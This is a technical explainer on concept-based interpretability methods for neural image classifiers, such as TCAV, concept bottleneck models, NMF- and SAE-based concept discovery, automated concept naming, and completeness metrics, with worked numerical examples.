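TCAV scores for the same concept can conflict between layers, and Nicolson and colleagues explain why this is to be expected. Suppose a step along a CAV v₁ at one layer always had the same effect as a step along a CAV v₂ at a later layer. If f is the computation between the layers, then f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every activation vector a. A single ReLU breaks this rule, because adding 1 to an input of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an input of −3 leaves the output at 0. Nicolson and colleagues prove that the rule can hold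 only if f is linear apart from a component that repeats exactly with every step of v₁, which is improbable in a trained network. TCAV therefore tests somewhat different versions of a concept at different layers.

A CAV can also depend on position. In a convolutional layer, each position in the grid has its own part of the CAV, and the length of that part shows how much the position can contribute to the sensitivity. Nicolson and colleagues call these lengths spatial norms. If every striped object in the probe set is on the left, the norms are large on the left and close to zero on the right, so the CAV stands for "striped on the left". The researchers used such CAVs to tell that a network distinguished the two sides. For a class defined as striped triangles on the left, "striped left" scored high, while the score for "striped right" often didn't differ significantly from chance.

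They applied all these checks to a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The concepts were 12 clinical signs, such as irregular streaks, and three possible distractions: dark corners, dark borders and a ruler in the picture. With random skin images as counterexamples, the classifiers for the clinical signs were only 50% to 65% accurate. Their accuracy rose to 60–75% when the counterexamples were images that doctors had labelled as lacking the sign.

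With the better classifiers, CAVs with opposite meanings were often each other's closest match. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the one for "irregular vascular structures" and zero or less with all the others, probably because both used the same counterexamples. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could produce meaningful scores. Without these checks, the scores would have looked convincing, since many agreed across layers and the irregular signs scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect.

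The position check showed a fault in the concept "dark borders", whose norms were largest at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example pictures made the classifiers more accurate. The results for "ruler" remained inconclusive, since its influence was positive at one layer and negative at another.

### Tampering with the examples

Since a few dozen pictures define a concept, anyone who can alter them can change the explanation without touching the network. Brown and Kvinge, in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, did this by adding a small change δ to each concept picture x, chosen to minimise

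‖f(x + δ) − μ‖.

Here f gives the activations at one layer, and μ is the average activation vector of another set of pictures. If μ comes from unrelated pictures, the original concept seems to stop mattering. If μ comes from pictures of another concept, the CAV comes to represent that concept instead. Each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range.

Researchers altered pictures of corgis so that they produced activations resembling those of honeycomb textures, which made "corgi" look important for the class "honeycomb". When they used altered pictures of stripes, the zebra class no longer appeared sensitive to stripes in two networks. They had designed those alterations on a third network, so an attacker doesn't always need access to the network being examined. They averaged their scores over 70 sets of random pictures, so repeating TCAV with new random pictures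 would not expose the attack.

Random noise also shifted the scores, so differences in image quality between the probe set and the training data may matter even if nobody is manipulating the scores. A sensible precaution is to recompute the CAV from independently sourced images and check that the original CAV detects the concept in them.

### Concepts that are hard for networks and people

An explanation that a network recognises bathrooms by their toilets assumes that the network can recognise toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training linear classifiers to detect listed concepts from the features of a standard ImageNet network. They scored each classifier by its average precision, adjusted for how rare the concept is. Average precision is high if the classifier ranks pictures with the concept above those without it.

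The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, a widely used probe set, and 37.5% for the scene classes that people use them to explain. For a collection of bird photographs, the median scores were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. The bathroom class scored 43.3%, higher than any of the five concepts that contributed most to its explanation, which ranged from toilets (39.9%) to screen doors (9.6%).

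Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This seems too strict. A network could combine weak evidence of a toilet, a shower and a bathtub into a confident "bathroom" without detecting any of them reliably, and a linear classifier can miss a concept that the network represents non-linearly. Still, a poorly detected concept gives an unreliable CAV, so there is reason to doubt a large weight on "screen door".

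In the same study, 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk were asked to mark which concepts were present in a picture and choose which of four classes the network had predicted. The explanations gave each concept a weight, and the concepts a participant marked determined each class's score.

| Concepts shown | Share of present concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
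| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |

People who saw example pictures of each class but no concepts were right 60.0% of the time and took 11.6 seconds. Participants could also choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing that longer ones were correct more often. Of these participants, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. Most had little experience with machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues note that developers might accept longer explanations.

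The limit of 32 applies to the number of concepts in an explanation, not to the length of the list they are chosen from. Canizales and colleagues searched lists of hundreds of words, and most of their minimal sets had eight concepts or fewer.

### Models that predict through a list

A concept bottleneck model builds the list into the network. One part, the concept encoder, turns the input into a score for each listed concept, and a second part predicts the class from these scores. Training needs examples labelled with both concepts and classes. The designer can train the two parts separately, or together by minimising a weighted sum of the errors on concepts and classes.

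The model is attractive because a user can correct it. If the encoder misses bone spurs in an X-ray, a radiologist can set the "bone spurs" score to 1, which updates the diagnosis. In principle, the model can't rely on grass unless "grass" is on the concept list, so a missing concept should reduce its accuracy without distorting the explanation.

Concept scores can contain information about things other than the named concept, which researchers call leakage. For example, the "striped" score might be 0.93 for zebras on grass and 0.88 for zebras on sand. A reader would interpret both as "striped", but the second part of the model can use the difference to detect grass.

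Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. Using images of handwritten digits with no fours or fives, they trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones from only the scores for "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true concept labels were always "no" and therefore useless for the task, but the model was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The encoder that produced the scores had been trained first, without odd or even labels, so its training gave it no incentive to include that information. A score reflects how far an image lies from the concept's boundary, and this distance depends partly on which digit the image shows.

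The second experiment tests a concept list that is too short. Three independent quantities x, y and z are each positive half the time, and the label is "yes" if at least two of them are positive. The list contains "x is positive" and "y is positive" but not "z is positive". The listed concepts determine the label when x and y have the same sign, but otherwise the label depends on z.

The measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, with ties counting half. Half of the "yes" examples and half of the "no" examples have x and y with different signs, so the true concept labels leave a quarter of the pairs tied. The best possible AUC from those labels is therefore 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. The bottleneck model, trained as a whole, reached 0.999. Its two scores also contained information about z, and each predicted the sign of z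 with an AUC of about 0.75, so reading the model's weights as the importance of x and y would have been misleading.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 is a common remedy, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an ad hoc limit on the information that gets through. Rounding reduces the problem but doesn't remove it: Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal a surprising amount about an image.

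Researchers can measure leakage by calculating how much more information about the class a predicted concept carries than its true value does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an excess of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model and 0.108 for a probabilistic variant. A third design scored 0.002, but it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts, so a low value does not prove that the concepts explain the prediction.

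*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. In a test on bird species with only 22 concepts, a model without leakage was 47.6% accurate. Adding 500 unlabelled activations beside the concepts raised accuracy to 73.3%. Training also penalised errors the larger model made when given the true concept values, so the model learned to respond to corrections. The two models detected the concepts about equally well. For the average species, they shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted concepts, about as many as two copies of the model without leakage did.

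This is good evidence that leakage need not spoil the use of the listed concepts. The explanation is still incomplete, because the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy come from information that nobody has named. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial but considers it useful. That is reasonable for a birdwatcher who wants to identify the right species, but an auditor looking for a forbidden feature would have to search the 500 unlabelled activations.

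### Longer lists from captions and language models

A longer list might avoid the problems of short ones. Canizales and colleagues started with about 13,000 words common in photograph captions. They kept those with an entry in a dictionary of well-defined words, then removed near-synonyms and words too close to the class names, which left 1,500.

Language models can write the list too. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a procedure that asks a model for, among other things, what is most commonly seen around each class. The procedure then removes duplicates, phrases longer than 30 characters, and phrases that nearly repeat a class name. For a dataset of small images in 100 classes, this filtering left about 17 of the original 26 concepts per class. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) compared model-written lists with human-written ones and reported that concepts from GPT-3 gave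 better accuracy with one training image per class and were less than one percentage point worse on average with more images.

Accuracy is a poor test of a list, however, because a model can be accurate even when its concepts are meaningless. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced every concept name in one language-guided model with random words, such as "bird pizza". The model could still classify pictures correctly using only one or two of these concepts. This worked because the annotation procedure had checked each training picture only for the concepts assigned to its class, so the label "bird pizza" revealed the species.

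*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a related control, shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. Any accuracy above chance must then come from something other than the concepts. The paper also reports strong leakage in a well-known design that needs no human concept labels, because the final step uses class information in the continuous scores. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses random strings and terms from Roman law as controls. Anyone who presents a machine-written list should include a control of this kind.

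A language model also tends to list what people associate with a class. For horses, it would probably list saddles and fences, but not the line of text in the corner that the classifier used to recognize horse pictures in Lapuschkin and colleagues' study. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that models built on machine-written lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that the lists leave out information in the images.

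### Erasing the whole list

In May 2026, Canizales and colleagues proposed a direct test of whether a list is large enough. They erase every listed concept from the activations of each image and run the rest of the network. If the prediction survives, the network must have used something that the erasure left behind. Their measure is

α = images whose prediction changes / all images,

so 1 − α is the share of predictions that survive.

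They applied the test to CLIP, used as a classifier of animals and vehicles, with three methods of erasing concepts. With a list of 50 concepts, α was 0.875 for LEACE, which removes everything a linear classifier could use to detect a concept, and below 0.5 for the other two methods. With 150 concepts, α was at least 0.75 for all three. The researchers chose 150 as a compromise because longer lists take much longer to search.

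One list contained the 150 concepts with the strongest average activation in the images. With the 150 most frequent caption words instead, α was below 0.375 for two of the methods, and the list had to grow to 650 words for α to reach 0.75. The choice of words can therefore matter more than the length of the list.

A low α is good evidence that something is missing, but a high α doesn't prove that the list is complete. Take the network that uses only grass, and a photograph with activations (3, 0) and a zebra logit of 2 × 3 = 6. Erasing "striped" means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along its CAV:

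(3, 0) − 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.92, −1.44).

The zebra logit falls to 3.84. If the horse logit stays at 5, the prediction changes, and the photograph counts in favour of a concept list without grass.

A long list can also pass the test because erasing all its concepts removes almost all the information about the image. CLIP represents an image with 512 numbers, so removing 512 independent directions leaves nothing, whatever words they stand for. A stricter test would also erase an equally long list of random directions and report how much more often erasing the real list changes the prediction.

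### Why fix the list at all

With a fixed list, the user states a hypothesis before seeing the results. Someone who lists "striped", "grassy background" and "photographer's caption" can write down in advance which result would count against the network. A short list also limits false alarms. Testing all 1,197 concepts in Broden at a significance threshold of 0.05 would produce about 60 significant results by chance even if the network used none of them. With ten concepts, the chance of one or more false alarms would be at most about 50%.

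The user also knows what each word was meant to mean, so they can spot failures. Nicolson and colleagues could tell that their melanoma CAVs were faulty because "regular" and "irregular" are opposites, a check they could not have applied to two unnamed directions. The same list and pictures can be used for several networks, or for one network before and after retraining, so that differences in the scores aren't due to a change of concepts. Canizales and colleagues point out that the words can also suit the audience, with clinical terms for dermatologists and simpler ones for students.

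To get these benefits, the user has to list rival explanations as well as the expected one. For zebras, that means including the background, the other animals in the picture and any text at the edge, with examples in which these concepts vary independently. Pictures of striped animals on sand and of plain animals on grass would have separated the two directions that were confounded in the first probe set.

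## How to learn concepts from a network's activations

Someone who can't list every rival explanation in advance can instead learn the concepts from the network's activations. The explanation of a zebra classifier can then include grass if the pictures contain grass and the layer responds to it.

### The common procedure

Poché and colleagues describe four steps that methods of this kind usually follow:

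1. **Collect activations.** Choose a layer, run many inputs through the network up to that layer, and record the activations.
2. **Fit a dictionary.** Find a set of vectors whose combinations approximately rebuild the recorded activations. Each vector in the dictionary is a learned concept.
3. **Interpret each entry.** Look at the inputs that contain the most of it and give it a name.
4. **Estimate importance.** Measure how much each entry contributes to the output.

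*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) treats the second step as a case of dictionary learning, an established problem in statistics, and the fourth as an attribution method applied to concepts instead of pixels. In principle, one can therefore combine any dictionary with any attribution method. For example, one can apply Integrated Gradients to the amounts of each concept in a photograph.

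In their framework for concept explanations, Kůr and colleagues describe the dictionary as a pair of functions. An encoder turns activations into amounts of each concept, and a decoder turns these amounts back into activations. Running the rest of the network on the rebuilt activations gives an imitation of the original model. The concept attributions explain the imitation's output, which differs from the original output if the activations are not rebuilt exactly.

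Three common rules for attributing an output to concepts are to remove one concept, to add one concept to an empty input, and to multiply each concept's amount by its gradient. They give the same answer if the decoder and the rest of the network only compute weighted sums, but they can disagree otherwise. Suppose the output is the product of two concepts' amounts, both equal to 1. Removing either concept lowers the output by 1, while adding either one alone to an empty input doesn't change it. The attributions add up to 2 under the first rule and 0 under the second, although the output is 1.

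### Clustering image segments

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* presents Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), a method that finds concepts by grouping pieces of images. In the experiments, ACE started from 50 training images of one class and cut each image up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The large segments tend to contain objects, and the small ones contain parts and textures. ACE then enlarges each segment to the network's input size, fills the empty area with grey, and records the activations.

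ACE builds the dictionary with k-means clustering, which assigns each activation vector to the nearest of 25 centres. It keeps the 40 segments closest to each centre and drops clusters that are too small or come from only one or a few images. This should remove, for example, a patch of grass that appears in a single picture of a police van. Fifty images yield about 7,250 segments, and 25 clusters of 40 hold at most 1,000, so ACE discards at least 86% of the segments. It then estimates the importance of each remaining cluster with a TCAV score, using the cluster's segments as the example pictures.

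In a network trained on ImageNet, the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. The researchers inspected 50 training images of basketball and found a jersey in 48. They also scattered pieces of each class's four most important concepts over blank images. For 20 of the 100 classes, including zebras, the network classified more than 80% of these images correctly. Patches of skin were apparently enough for it to classify an image as a zebra, without the animal's outline.

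ACE's stretched segments on grey backgrounds look unlike the photographs the network was trained on, so their activations may partly reflect the grey. ACE can also return several versions of what a person would call one concept, such as wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces. A more basic limitation is that ACE puts each segment in exactly one cluster, even if the segment shows two things.

### Splitting activations into parts

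Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) removes that limitation by letting each activation vector contain several concepts in different amounts. If A is a table with one row of activations per image or crop, NMF looks for two smaller tables, U and W, that minimise

‖A − UW‖², with no negative numbers in U or W.

Each row of W is a concept, and each row of U lists how much of each concept one crop contains. The activations must also be non-negative, as they are after a ReLU.

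Suppose three crops have activations (2, 0, 1), (0, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 1). Two concepts, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0), rebuild all of them exactly. If the class logit is a weighted sum of the activations with weights (0.5, 1, 1), one unit of the first concept adds 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2 to the logit, and one unit of the second adds 1 × 3 = 3.

| Crop | Activations | Amount of concept 1 | Amount of concept 2 | Logit |
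|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| 2 | (0, 3, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| 3 | (2, 3, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

The third crop contains both concepts, and its logit of 5 divides into 2 and 3. Clustering can't divide it this way. With two clusters, k-means puts the third crop with the second, because they are closest together, and represents both by their average, (1, 3, 0.5), whose logit of 4 is too high for the second crop and too low for the third. The explanation of the third crop would also leave out the first concept.

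The factorisation is not always unique. Suppose the data had contained only the activations (2, 3, 1) and (4, 3, 2). The same two concepts rebuild them, with amounts (1, 1) and (2, 1), but so do the concepts (2, 3, 1) and (2, 0, 1), with amounts (1, 0) and (1, 1). In the second dictionary, the crop with activations (2, 3, 1) contains a single concept that contributes the whole 5. Both dictionaries fit perfectly, and we can't choose between them from the data because no crop shows the concept (0, 3, 0) on its own. Varied pictures therefore matter here as much as they do in a probe set.

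*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method of this kind called ICE. Instead of segments, ICE uses the activation vector at each position in the last convolutional layer's grid. A 7 by 7 grid provides 49 vectors per photograph. ICE factorises the vectors from all the images of one class. For a new photograph, it keeps the concepts fixed and fits only the amount of each concept at each position, which gives a small heatmap for each concept.

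In many networks, only averaging over positions and a weighted sum lie between this layer and the logit. The logit then has the form

S = Σ (average amount of concept k) × (w · p_k) + remainder + b,

where p_k is the concept's vector, w holds the class weights and b is a constant. The remainder is the contribution of whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild. The weight w · p_k is the same for every photograph, so the class-wide explanation is a list of these weights and the single-prediction explanation multiplies each one by an amount.

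Zhang and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions and allows negative amounts. PCA reproduced the network's outputs slightly better than NMF did, but it may explain a photograph as fur minus grass, which is hard to picture. In tests, people found the concepts from NMF easier to interpret.

### Crops, earlier layers and concept maps

CRAFT, the method that Fel and colleagues applied to the astronaut photograph, also uses NMF, but on random crops. It enlarges each crop to the network's input size and averages the activations over positions to get one vector per crop. Modern networks are often trained on crops, so these images should resemble the training data more than segments on grey do. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts in all their experiments.

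ICE's factorisation uses the same concept vectors at every position, so the objection that it treats grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as different concepts doesn't follow. A better argument for using crops is that the user can look at a complete piece of a picture when naming the concept.

CRAFT adds a way to split up concepts that make no sense. A classifier has to separate the classes by its last layer, so it tends to push together the activations of images in the same class. Properties that were distinct in earlier layers can then end up in a single concept. If the top crops for a concept show both stripes and dry grass, the user takes the 10% of crops where that concept is strongest, records their activations at an earlier layer and factorises again. In a test with 73 people, both experts and laypeople judged about three times out of four that a crop fitted the resulting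 sub-concept better than its parent.

#### Importance from random changes

To estimate importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network and records the output Y. After many repetitions, it computes the total Sobol index of each concept i:

T_i = (average variance of Y when only concept i varies) / (variance of Y when all concepts vary).

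For the third crop in the example, Y = 2M₁ + 3M₂, where M₁ and M₂ are the random numbers. Each has a variance of 1/12, so the variance of Y is (4 + 9)/12. The indices are 4/13, or 0.31, for the first concept and 9/13, or 0.69, for the second. Their shares of the logit are 0.4 and 0.6, so squaring the effects exaggerates the difference. Squaring also removes the sign, so a concept that lowered the logit by 2 would have the same index as one that raised it by 2.

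The index includes interactions between concepts. If the output were M₁ × M₂, each concept would have an index of 4/7, and the two indices would add up to more than 1 because both include the joint effect. Fel and colleagues prefer this index to TCAV because gradients are noisy, especially far from the output. The index also ranked the concepts more faithfully in their removal tests. In the example, both concepts would have a TCAV score of 1.

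#### Where the concept is

A concept map shows which pixels are responsible for the amount of a concept in a photograph. It is made like a saliency map, but with the gradient of that amount instead of the gradient of the logit. The amount is the solution of a fitting problem, so there is usually no simple formula to differentiate. CRAFT therefore uses implicit differentiation, which calculates how the best fit changes when the activations change slightly.

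In the three-number example, the concepts are perpendicular, so a formula does exist. The amount of the first concept in an activation vector a is (2a₁ + a₃)/5 as long as this is positive, and its gradient is (0.4, 0, 0.2). Multiplying this gradient by the gradient of the activations with respect to the pixels gives a basic map. Other methods, including Grad-CAM, can use the same derivative.

In the astronaut photograph, the maps placed "dirt" on the ground and "ski pants" on the astronaut's legs. The names come from crops of other pictures that the network classified as shovels. Fel and colleagues add that the network had probably never seen an astronaut's trousers in training. But a dictionary built from those pictures can describe an astronaut only in terms of what they contain, so it would express the suit as the nearest available entry, much as a fixed concept list would. Before trusting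 the name, one should check how well the dictionary rebuilds the activations of this photograph.

### Concepts with more than one direction

A wheel looks different from the side and from the front, so a layer may need two directions to represent it. NMF would probably list the two directions as separate concepts. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) instead defines a concept as a subspace, which contains every linear combination of one or more directions.

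The MCD method collects the activation vectors at each position, as ICE does, and then expresses each vector as a combination of as few of the others as possible. Rebuilding a vector takes fewer others when they come from the same subspace, so these combinations show which vectors belong together. A clustering step separates the groups, and PCA finds the main directions within each group. The number of directions can differ between concepts.

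MCD also adds a subspace, perpendicular to all the concepts, for everything they leave out. Any activation vector φ then splits in exactly one way into a part φ_l for each concept and a leftover part. The relevance of a concept is w · φ_l. These concept attributions are complete, meaning that the relevances of all the parts, including the leftover, add up to the logit minus its constant term.

The leftover can matter. With the two concepts from the factorisation example, the vector (3, 3, 0) splits into (2.4, 0, 1.2), (0, 3, 0) and a leftover of (0.6, 0, −1.2). Under the weights (0.5, 1, 1), these contribute 2.4, 3 and −0.9, which add up to 4.5. But the −0.9 comes from a part of the activations that nobody has named. The sum would be exact for any set of subspaces, so an exact total isn't evidence of a good dictionary. Users should see the leftover's share alongside the named concepts.

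Vielhaben and colleagues report that they need far fewer subspaces than single directions to account for the same share of the model's output. However, a subspace can hold quite different patterns. MCD measures a concept's presence by the length of φ_l, which is the same for a vector and its opposite, so two crops with equal scores may have little in common.

In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues combine the subspaces with ACE's use of segments. Their method, HU-MCD, cuts up 400 images per class with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained to outline objects and their parts. It avoids grey filling by passing a mask through the classifier along with the image and discarding the activations that depend only on the masked area. The first layer still processes the whole image, so a thin band around each segment preserves its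 outline. Without that band, a cut-out tyre could lose its shape.

Forty-one people did a matching task like the one in the ConEx study, again with five concepts to choose from. They were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD; guessing would give 20%. They called about half of MCD's concepts recognisable, but these looked so similar that people struggled to tell them apart. The results also depend on how each method displays a concept. HU-MCD's clean outlines would be easier to match than MCD's blocky patches of the feature grid, even if the underlying subspaces were equally good.

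### Sparse autoencoders

The methods above usually produce a few dozen concepts for one class. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a much larger dictionary, often with more entries than the layer has activations, and uses only a few of them for any one input. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on the image activations of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

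An SAE is itself a small network. For an activation vector a, it computes

c = ReLU(Ea) and â = Dc.

The matrix E is the encoder, and c lists the amount of each concept. The matrix D is the decoder, and its columns are the dictionary. Training adjusts both to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ c_i.

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises the total amount of all concepts, which drives most amounts to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Training needs no labels. Unlike NMF, an SAE can handle negative activations and computes the amounts for a new image in a single pass, without solving a new fitting problem.

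The penalty makes the SAE systematically understate how much of a concept is present. Suppose that an entry has length 1 and the activations extend 3 units along it. Without the penalty, the best amount c would be 3, but minimising (3 − c)² + λc gives c = 3 − λ/2, which is 2.8 when λ = 0.4. One of the SAE variants that Poché and colleagues list, the Top-k SAE, doesn't need this penalty because it keeps only the k largest amounts and sets the others to zero.

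The penalty can also favour entries that combine concepts. If every dictionary entry has length 1, representing the earlier activations (2, 3, 1) with separate entries for the two concepts requires amounts of √5 and 3, which total 5.24. A single entry pointing along (2, 3, 1) requires only √14, or 3.74. If stripes and grass often occur together, training may therefore produce an entry for "stripes on grass" even though the layer represents them separately. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity doesn't guarantee that an entry matches a human concept, though they found that entries often did.

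To measure each concept's importance, they trained a new linear classifier on the concept amounts, so that a concept's contribution to a logit is its amount times a weight. For each of two junkyard photographs, "corrosion" contributed the most, followed by "car" in one and "tractor" in the other. These contributions explain the new classifier. To explain an existing classifier, one has to feed the rebuilt activations back into it and apply an attribution method, such as multiplying each amount by its gradient.

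### Choices before fitting

The last layer before the final weighted sum is the easiest place to start because concept weights are constant there, contributions add up, and the activations tend to reflect objects and parts more than edges and colours. Vielhaben and colleagues limit their relevance scores to this layer, although their method can find concepts at any layer. For ACE, the researchers compared several layers and chose a slightly earlier one as a compromise between textures and objects. The main reason to go further back is that concepts merge near the output. CRAFT begins with a late layer and moves to an earlier one only for entries that nobody can interpret, which seems sensible. Text models also require a choice of which tokens to use. Poché and colleagues recommend a single summary token for classification and every token for text generation.

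No single number of concepts is correct. ACE starts with 25 clusters and CRAFT with 25 concepts, while Zhang and colleagues tried 5 to 50 and found that larger dictionaries reproduced the network's outputs better. But larger dictionaries also take longer to read and contain more near-duplicates, while dictionaries that are too small group unrelated things together. HU-MCD sets the number to the average number of segments per image. This adapts to the class, but it can be too low because different images may contain different kinds of parts. If half the photographs show one set of five things and the other half show five others, the rule gives five concepts when ten are needed. It is safer to fit dictionaries of several sizes and see which concepts persist.

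A dictionary for one class can describe that class in detail and needs relatively few images. Zhang and colleagues fitted one for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. But the entries of different dictionaries don't correspond, so a user can't find out which concepts separate zebras from horses by comparing the two classes' dictionaries. Doing that requires a single dictionary fitted on both classes. MCD and HU-MCD can fit a dictionary to one class or to several. Rao and colleagues used the most general dictionary, which they fitted on a broad collection of captioned pictures and reused for four classification tasks. A general dictionary saves work, but it may lack the fine distinctions that a narrow task requires.

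The user must also decide which images represent a class. Fel and colleagues select the images that the network classifies as zebras, because they aim to explain the network's predictions rather than the human labels. This selection includes horses that the network mistakes for zebras and excludes zebras that it fails to recognize. Someone who wants to know why the network misses those zebras should select images by their true label instead. With either method, rare errors have little influence on the fit. If 2% of the images classified as zebras show horses, describing the horses well barely reduces the reconstruction error, so it is better to fit a separate dictionary on the errors alone, provided there are enough of them.

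### Naming the entries

The usual way to name a concept is to look at the crops or images that contain the most of it. For ACE, 30 people described sets of segments in one word. On average, 56% chose the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77% of the answers. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The choice of name matters because testing whether the network uses faces requires different pictures from testing whether it uses people. The top examples are also the most extreme. An entry whose strongest crops all show stripes may respond moderately to fences and railings, so the user should also look at crops with moderate responses.

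*Discover-then-Name* automates the naming of concepts for CLIP, which represents pictures and words in the same space. Each dictionary entry is a vector in that space, so Rao and colleagues compare it with the vectors for the 20,000 most frequent English words and choose the word with the highest cosine similarity. An ordinary classifier has no word vectors, so this method doesn't work on its activations without some mapping to CLIP.

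The procedure always returns a word, even if none fits. It gave two different entries a name for bridges. When the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each entry got the right one. When they removed the word for bridges, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent bridge of each type. A reader who saw only "lisbon" would badly misunderstand the concept. In a user study, entries with lower cosines were less coherent and had less accurate names, so a low cosine is some warning of a bad name. It would therefore help to report the cosine with each name and leave entries below a threshold unnamed.

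A language model can write a longer description. In *LLEXICORP*, Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025) used one to name single channels of an image classifier, and the same procedure would work for entries of a learned dictionary. They gave GPT-4o, which accepts images, the pictures in which a channel was most relevant, with heatmaps, and asked it to describe what the pictures have in common. Their instructions required a pattern that a convolutional filter could recognise. One description was "circular holes or openings with a distinct rim", based on cassette reels and the entrances of birdhouses. In a photograph of a lizard, the same channel responded to the eye.

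Twenty-one volunteers rated the descriptions of five concepts in each of eight images. They agreed 78% of the time that the description matched the common pattern, and disagreed 11% of the time. For the most relevant concept in each image, they agreed 94% of the time. They agreed only 61% of the time that the description identified the highlighted area of the photograph being explained. These figures probably overstate the quality of the descriptions, since accepting a description is easier than arriving at the same one independently, as participants in the ACE study had to.

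GPT-4o also explains how each concept relates to the prediction, but it can add reasons that don't come from the network. For example, one channel represented wooden sticks lying side by side, and it responded to French fries in a photograph that the network classified as a cheeseburger. GPT-4o's explanation was that people often eat fries with cheeseburgers. Its description of the pattern is a useful label, but the procedure doesn't test whether this association is why the channel supports "cheeseburger" in the network. Someone would have to check that guess by editing the fries out of the picture.

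## How to check that learned concepts describe the model

A learned dictionary can leave out something the network relies on even if every entry has a sensible name. A first check is therefore concept completeness, which is how much of the model's output one can recover from the concepts alone.

### Recovering the output from the concepts

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned concept completeness into a score. For each input, they compute how closely the activations line up with each concept and set low values to zero. A small network learns to turn these numbers back into activations, and the rest of the original network then classifies the input. The score is

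η = (accuracy from the concepts − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the original model − chance accuracy).

A classifier of film reviews was right 90% of the time, and guessing would be right 50%. Four learned concepts had a completeness score of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4, or about 89%.

A single missing concept can reduce the completeness score to zero. Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever an odd number of its concepts are present, and each concept is independently present half the time. Someone who knows whether each concept is present, except for one, can only guess the answer. Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the credit in such cases. Their measure, ConceptSHAP, is the average gain in completeness when a concept is added to the set, over every possible order of adding the concepts. With two concepts in the example, each gains 0 if it is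 added first and 1 if it is added second, so each gets 0.5.

In the film reviews, one concept covered direct criticism, such as "worst" and "awful", and another covered milder negative wording. Adding phrases typical of the first concept to the end of the reviews lowered the classifier's average score from 0.516 to 0.103, while phrases typical of the second lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the second concept had the higher ConceptSHAP value, 0.306 compared with 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suspect that it helps with weakly negative reviews that the first concept does not cover. A concept with a high value therefore helps to recover many decisions but may have only a modest effect on each one.

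The completeness score compares predictions with the true labels, so it can be high even when predictions made from the concepts differ from the network's. If both sets of predictions are 90% accurate but are wrong on different reviews, the score is a perfect 1 although they disagree on 20% of the reviews.

### From rebuilt activations to outputs

Kůr and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the outputs directly. They define three errors, each a root mean square over the inputs:

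- **Reconstruction error** is the distance between the original activations and the ones the dictionary rebuilds.
- **Fidelity error** is the difference between the model's output and the output it computes from the rebuilt activations.
- **Completeness error** is the smallest difference from the model's output that any function of the concept amounts could achieve.

In September 2026, they proved that

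completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

L is a Lipschitz constant of the output stage, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the activations. The first inequality holds because the functions allowed in the definition of completeness error include rebuilding the activations and running the rest of the network on them.

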